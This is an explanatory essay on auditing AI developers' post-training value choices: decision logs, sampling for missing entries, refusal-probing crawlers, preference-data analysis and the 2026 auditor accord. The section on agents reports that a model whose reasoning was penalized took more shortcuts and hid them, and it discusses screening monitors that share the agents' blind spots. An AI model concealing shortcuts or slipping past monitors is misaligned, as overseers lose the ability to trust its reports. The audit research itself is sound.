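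The auditor needs a decision log, the data and configuration files under version control, checkpoints from between the training stages, and the right to rerun selected steps. Version control is software that keeps every earlier state of a file, along with who changed it and when. An entry in the log might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 147, written 9 March; the SFT run started on 11 March |
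| Choice | Remove every example answer that contains an apology |
| Other options | Keep them all; cut the apology and keep the rest of the answer |
| Reason | Testers disliked the apologetic tone, and cutting single sentences left some answers garbled |
| Who decided | The data lead, on a proposal from a coding agent |
| What it could affect | Refusals, and so the neutral share on contested questions |
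| Measured effect | Added 2 April: −2 points with the current author of the example answers, −14 with the previous one; standard error 0.7 |
| Files | The filter's code, the data before and after, and the checkpoints on either side |
| When to look again | If the author of the example answers changes |

Configuration files can omit details that affect training. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built the post-training toolkit AlignTune, describe a library that speeds up training by altering another widely used library. Training can differ between two runs with identical settings if their programs load the libraries in a different order. The record therefore has to include the software versions and the code that started the run.

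Lyngkhoi and colleagues also warn that teams often scatter reward functions, the rules that score answers during training, across their code, making it hard to audit which rules applied to each experiment. AlignTune keeps 43 reward functions in one registry. One example combines length, sentiment and safety with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the sentiment rule favours a positive tone, a cheerful case for open borders could outscore a sober account of both sides. An auditor whose log mentioned only a "composite reward" would have no reason to check for this effect.

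An auditor who doubts a choice in preference optimisation can rerun that stage alone from the checkpoint saved after SFT, which makes the rerun affordable. With typical variation between seeds, three runs of each option would confirm a 14-point effect but not a 2-point one.

### Looking for missing entries

A log can be accurate in every entry and still leave out the decisions that matter. The auditor tests for this by comparing the log with records the developer kept for other purposes.

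The code history is a good place to start. The auditor lists every change to a data file, filter, grading prompt or setting, draws 60 at random, and looks for the matching log entries. If all 60 have one, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the changes are missing from the log, because

$$1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

Training software automatically records the runs that a team abandoned as well as the one it kept, so an auditor can also use these run records to find runs that the log doesn't explain. If the records contain 14 runs and the log explains three, the auditor should ask how the team chose among the rest.

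Some choices leave no file, such as a team leader's instructions to raters over a call about how to treat political prompts. An auditor can find these only through interviews. The auditor should question people separately, before they reread the log, and ask what the team argued about, since people remember arguments better than settings.

Two incomplete lists can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use this method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the code and run records yield 60 value-laden decisions, the interviews yield 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The interviews caught 24 of the 60, or 40%, so the 40 decisions they found are probably about 40% of the total:

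$$N \approx \frac{60 \times 40}{24} = 100$$

The two lists together contain 76 different decisions, so about 24 have escaped both.

That estimate is probably too low, because the method assumes that the lists are independent. A decision that caused a long dispute is likely to have left both code changes and memories. The problem is worse for defaults, because a team that never changed a toolkit's preset reward weights made no edit and remembers no decision. To find these, the auditor has to go through the full list of available settings and ask about the ones nobody changed.

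If an engineer first explains a filter in an interview a year after it was used, the auditor should record the explanation as a recollection and give the date of the interview.

### Three levels of access

Most outsiders have much less to work with. What they can learn about a post-training choice depends on their access and on whether the developer wrote it down.

| Access | Unpublished choices | Unrecorded choices |
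|---|---|---|
| Public documents | A gap where an explanation should be | The same gap |
| Answers from the deployed model | Effects, if someone asks the right questions | Effects, with nothing to mark them as unrecorded |
| Internal material | The choice, its date and its reason | The choice, where it left traces in code, data or runs; the reason only as people remember it |

The technical report might mention the apology filter only in a phrase about filtering for quality. Someone who tests the model could discover that it refuses less often than its predecessor, but a new author for the example answers or a change in the ratings could have the same effect. An auditor with the code can find the filter in an afternoon and rerun the training without it.

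### Working backwards from a model's answers

Rager and colleagues built a crawler that lists the topics a model refuses to discuss, without access to its training data. They write the start of the model's reply, such as a statement that it remembers the full list of forbidden topics, and the model continues with a list. The crawler keeps the first ten terms and discards near-duplicates. For each new term, it has the model write six requests for help, then sends them back to the model as user messages. If the model refuses at least half the time, the crawler marks the term as forbidden and uses it to start another list. Finally, a language model groups the terms into topics.

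Tülu 3's safety data are public, so the crawler's results can be checked against them. Of the 36 topics in the data, the crawler found 30 by the paper's category counts (the abstract gives 31). Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. But "subjective questions", the topic most likely to cover whether immigration should stop, was one of the two that only the crawler found. Both methods missed some requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to share a dream.

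The crawler was more useful on a version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that asking the model directly did not reveal. It also found a problem with a model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove this censorship. A compressed version refused questions on ten groups of political topics, all of which the full-precision version answered. One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that the company had tested the full version but was serving the compressed one to customers. Perplexity fixed the fault in April 2025. Compression is usually considered a cost saving, so a log of value-laden choices might omit it, and auditors should therefore test the exact model that users get.

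Rager and colleagues acknowledge that their crawler cannot identify where a refusal comes from. A developer may have trained it deliberately, or the model may have generalised from examples on a related topic, and telling which requires the training data. The crawler also needs an interface that lets outsiders write the start of the model's reply, which Anthropic offered at the time but OpenAI, Google and xAI did not. It detects only refusals, so it would miss a model that argues for open borders whenever anyone asks.

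### Working backwards from the data

If the auditor has the ratings but not the instructions behind them, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) offers a way to reconstruct principles that would explain them. The problem is to find a short list of principles $c$ that lets a language model $M$ reproduce the original ratings as well as possible:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |c| \le n$$

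Here $p_o$ are the original ratings, $p_M(c)$ are the ratings that $M$ gives when it follows the principles, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of ratings match. A language model first proposes candidate principles. The method then groups similar ones, keeps one from each group, tests these against the ratings, and discards those that do poorly.

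How well a set of principles can predict ratings depends on how much the raters disagree. If raters split 69 to 31 on every pair and the data include only one rater's choice for each, even principles that always predict the majority choice will agree with only about 69% of the ratings. The same score would be poor if raters never disagreed. High agreement also doesn't show that the principles match the developer's actual instructions. If balanced answers on immigration also tend to be longer, "prefer balance" and "prefer length" may predict the ratings equally well, although the developer asked for only one of them.

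Findeis (2026) reports in his Cambridge thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, that the method can detect unknown biases in ratings and differences between groups of users. He also describes Feedback Forensics, a toolkit that builds on the method to measure which personality traits a set of ratings encourages and which traits a model displays. Expert raters, non-expert raters and language models encouraged different traits. A developer that replaces its human raters with a model could use the toolkit to check how the switch changed the traits its ratings encourage. The results would still be only a starting point for questions to the developer, because they would not reproduce the missing instructions.

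Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what preference data will teach a model before anyone trains on them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity inside a model into many features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a refusal. For each pair $i$, they measured how much more strongly a group of features appeared in the winning answer than in the losing one. Calling this $u_i$, they compared a chosen set of pairs $S$ with all the others:

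$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in S}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin S}[u_i]$$

Suppose refusal features score 0.30 higher in winning answers than in losing ones on immigration, and 0.05 lower on other subjects. Then $\Delta$ is 0.35, and training on the data will probably make the model refuse more on immigration than on other subjects.

Bhalla and colleagues tested such predictions by training Llama 3.1 on Dolci, the post-training data that Ai2 released with Olmo 3. Predictions based on features more common in winning answers across whole regions of the data accounted for 90% of the variation in what changed during DPO. For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, predictions accounted for 58%, partly because many of those prompts make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so predictions for other prompts may be less accurate.

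The method showed that some of the pairs reward answers that comply with unsafe requests. The model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before, and so did three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Ai2 had disclosed this choice by publishing all the data, but a reader could easily miss its effect.

The researchers found unwanted lessons more easily than they removed them. They tried to suppress four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattery in replies about speculative physics and invented links to sensitive resources, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. They also removed pairs that encouraged questionable fan fiction, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour. They then found a larger set of similar examples in the SFT data. An auditor who traces a behaviour to one training stage should therefore also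 search the earlier stages.

An interpretability tool's failure to find a trait is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models that researchers had deliberately given a known trait, and found that the way they trained the trait affected how easily the tools could detect it. For one trait, changing how the training data was generated made the trait harder to detect under all three training methods. A developer could unintentionally make a choice harder to detect in the same way.

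### The auditors due by the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to hire outside auditors by signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, and have committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

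The auditors assess whether a company's controls work. Their remit does not appear to include value choices, so they could approve those controls without asking why a model won't discuss immigration. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the controls as monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keeping it from breaking into computer systems. "Alignment" could be stretched to cover how a model handles political questions, but the December statement connects it to "critical areas" and to models that access systems in unexpected ways.

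Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but her examples are persuasive. A firm that helped design the controls would be checking its own work if it also audited them. Customers might also mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. This risk is especially relevant to values, since people could easily take "the auditor found no problems" to mean that the model is even-handed. The timetable is also a difficulty, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

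A proper audit of safety training requires many of the same run records, grading prompts and configuration files as an audit of value choices. Extending a safety audit to cover value choices might therefore require a longer contract more than new access.

### When AI agents make the choices

An AI agent may have made some of the choices an auditor wants to trace. In the sample log entry, a coding agent proposed the apology filter and the data lead approved it. An agent could also make such a choice alone during a longer task.

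Using an agent helps in one way. It can log every command it runs and give a reason for each, which no engineer would put up with doing, so far fewer choices need to go unrecorded.

The record may be too long for a reviewer to read in full. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 decisions a day, of which 20 are value-laden, and one reviewer can check 160. A random sample of 160 would include, on average, fewer than two of the 20. Now suppose a screening model flags 80% of the value-laden decisions and 5% of the others. The reviewer would receive 16 value-laden decisions and 99 others, and could check all 115. The screening would still miss four value-laden decisions a day. If the agents run on the same model as the screening, these may be the ones that the agents also failed to identify as value-laden.

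A logged reason may also have little to do with the choice. Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which led the model to take more shortcuts but mention them less often. An auditor can test an agent's choice in a way that doesn't work on people, by restarting the agent from the same point and checking whether it decides the same way. If it removes the apologetic answers in 11 of 20 attempts and keeps them in the other nine, the choice was close to random, even if the log gives a sensible reason for it.

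Companies can also decide in advance which changes an agent must refer to a person. Changes to written principles, grading prompts and any filter that affects refusals are obvious candidates. For all other changes, the log should record who gave the agent its task, so that someone is accountable for the result.

### Whether audits are worth it

People who expect an audit may write their records for the auditor. A log of tidy reasons written after the fact could be worse than no log, because people may trust it. Rerunning randomly chosen entries makes false ones riskier for the developer. If ten of 100 entries report a false effect and a rerun always exposes one, five reruns have a 42% chance of catching at least one, and ten have a 67% chance. In practice, reruns would often miss false claims about small effects, and they can't test the recorded reasons for a choice. To check those, the auditor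 has to compare the log with messages from the time, so a company that has told its staff to avoid writing such messages will be hard to catch.

The expense of auditors' fees and reruns is a fair objection to outside audits, but keeping a log takes little time. If 20 of 100 decisions need a full entry at 20 minutes each and the other 80 need two minutes each, the whole log takes a little over nine hours. The teams behind Apertus and Marin are far smaller than Google and document much more, although publishing is part of their purpose. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for small companies would leave gaps in the market, and argues that expectations should match the risks. It would be reasonable to expect every developer to keep a log, and to require outside reruns only from developers whose models reach very large numbers of people.

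Better records can't answer the objection that a developer's choice was illegitimate. From a complete and honest log, an auditor might learn that three employees carefully discussed whether a model with hundreds of millions of users should talk about immigration, and decided that it should not. The auditor might also confirm that the training had the effect they wanted. Neither finding gives the employees the right to make that decision. If, as Coyne argues, raters on politically controversial questions should have authority because of whom they represent, the auditor also needs to check how the company selected the raters, what it asked them, and whether it accepted their answer when it disagreed.
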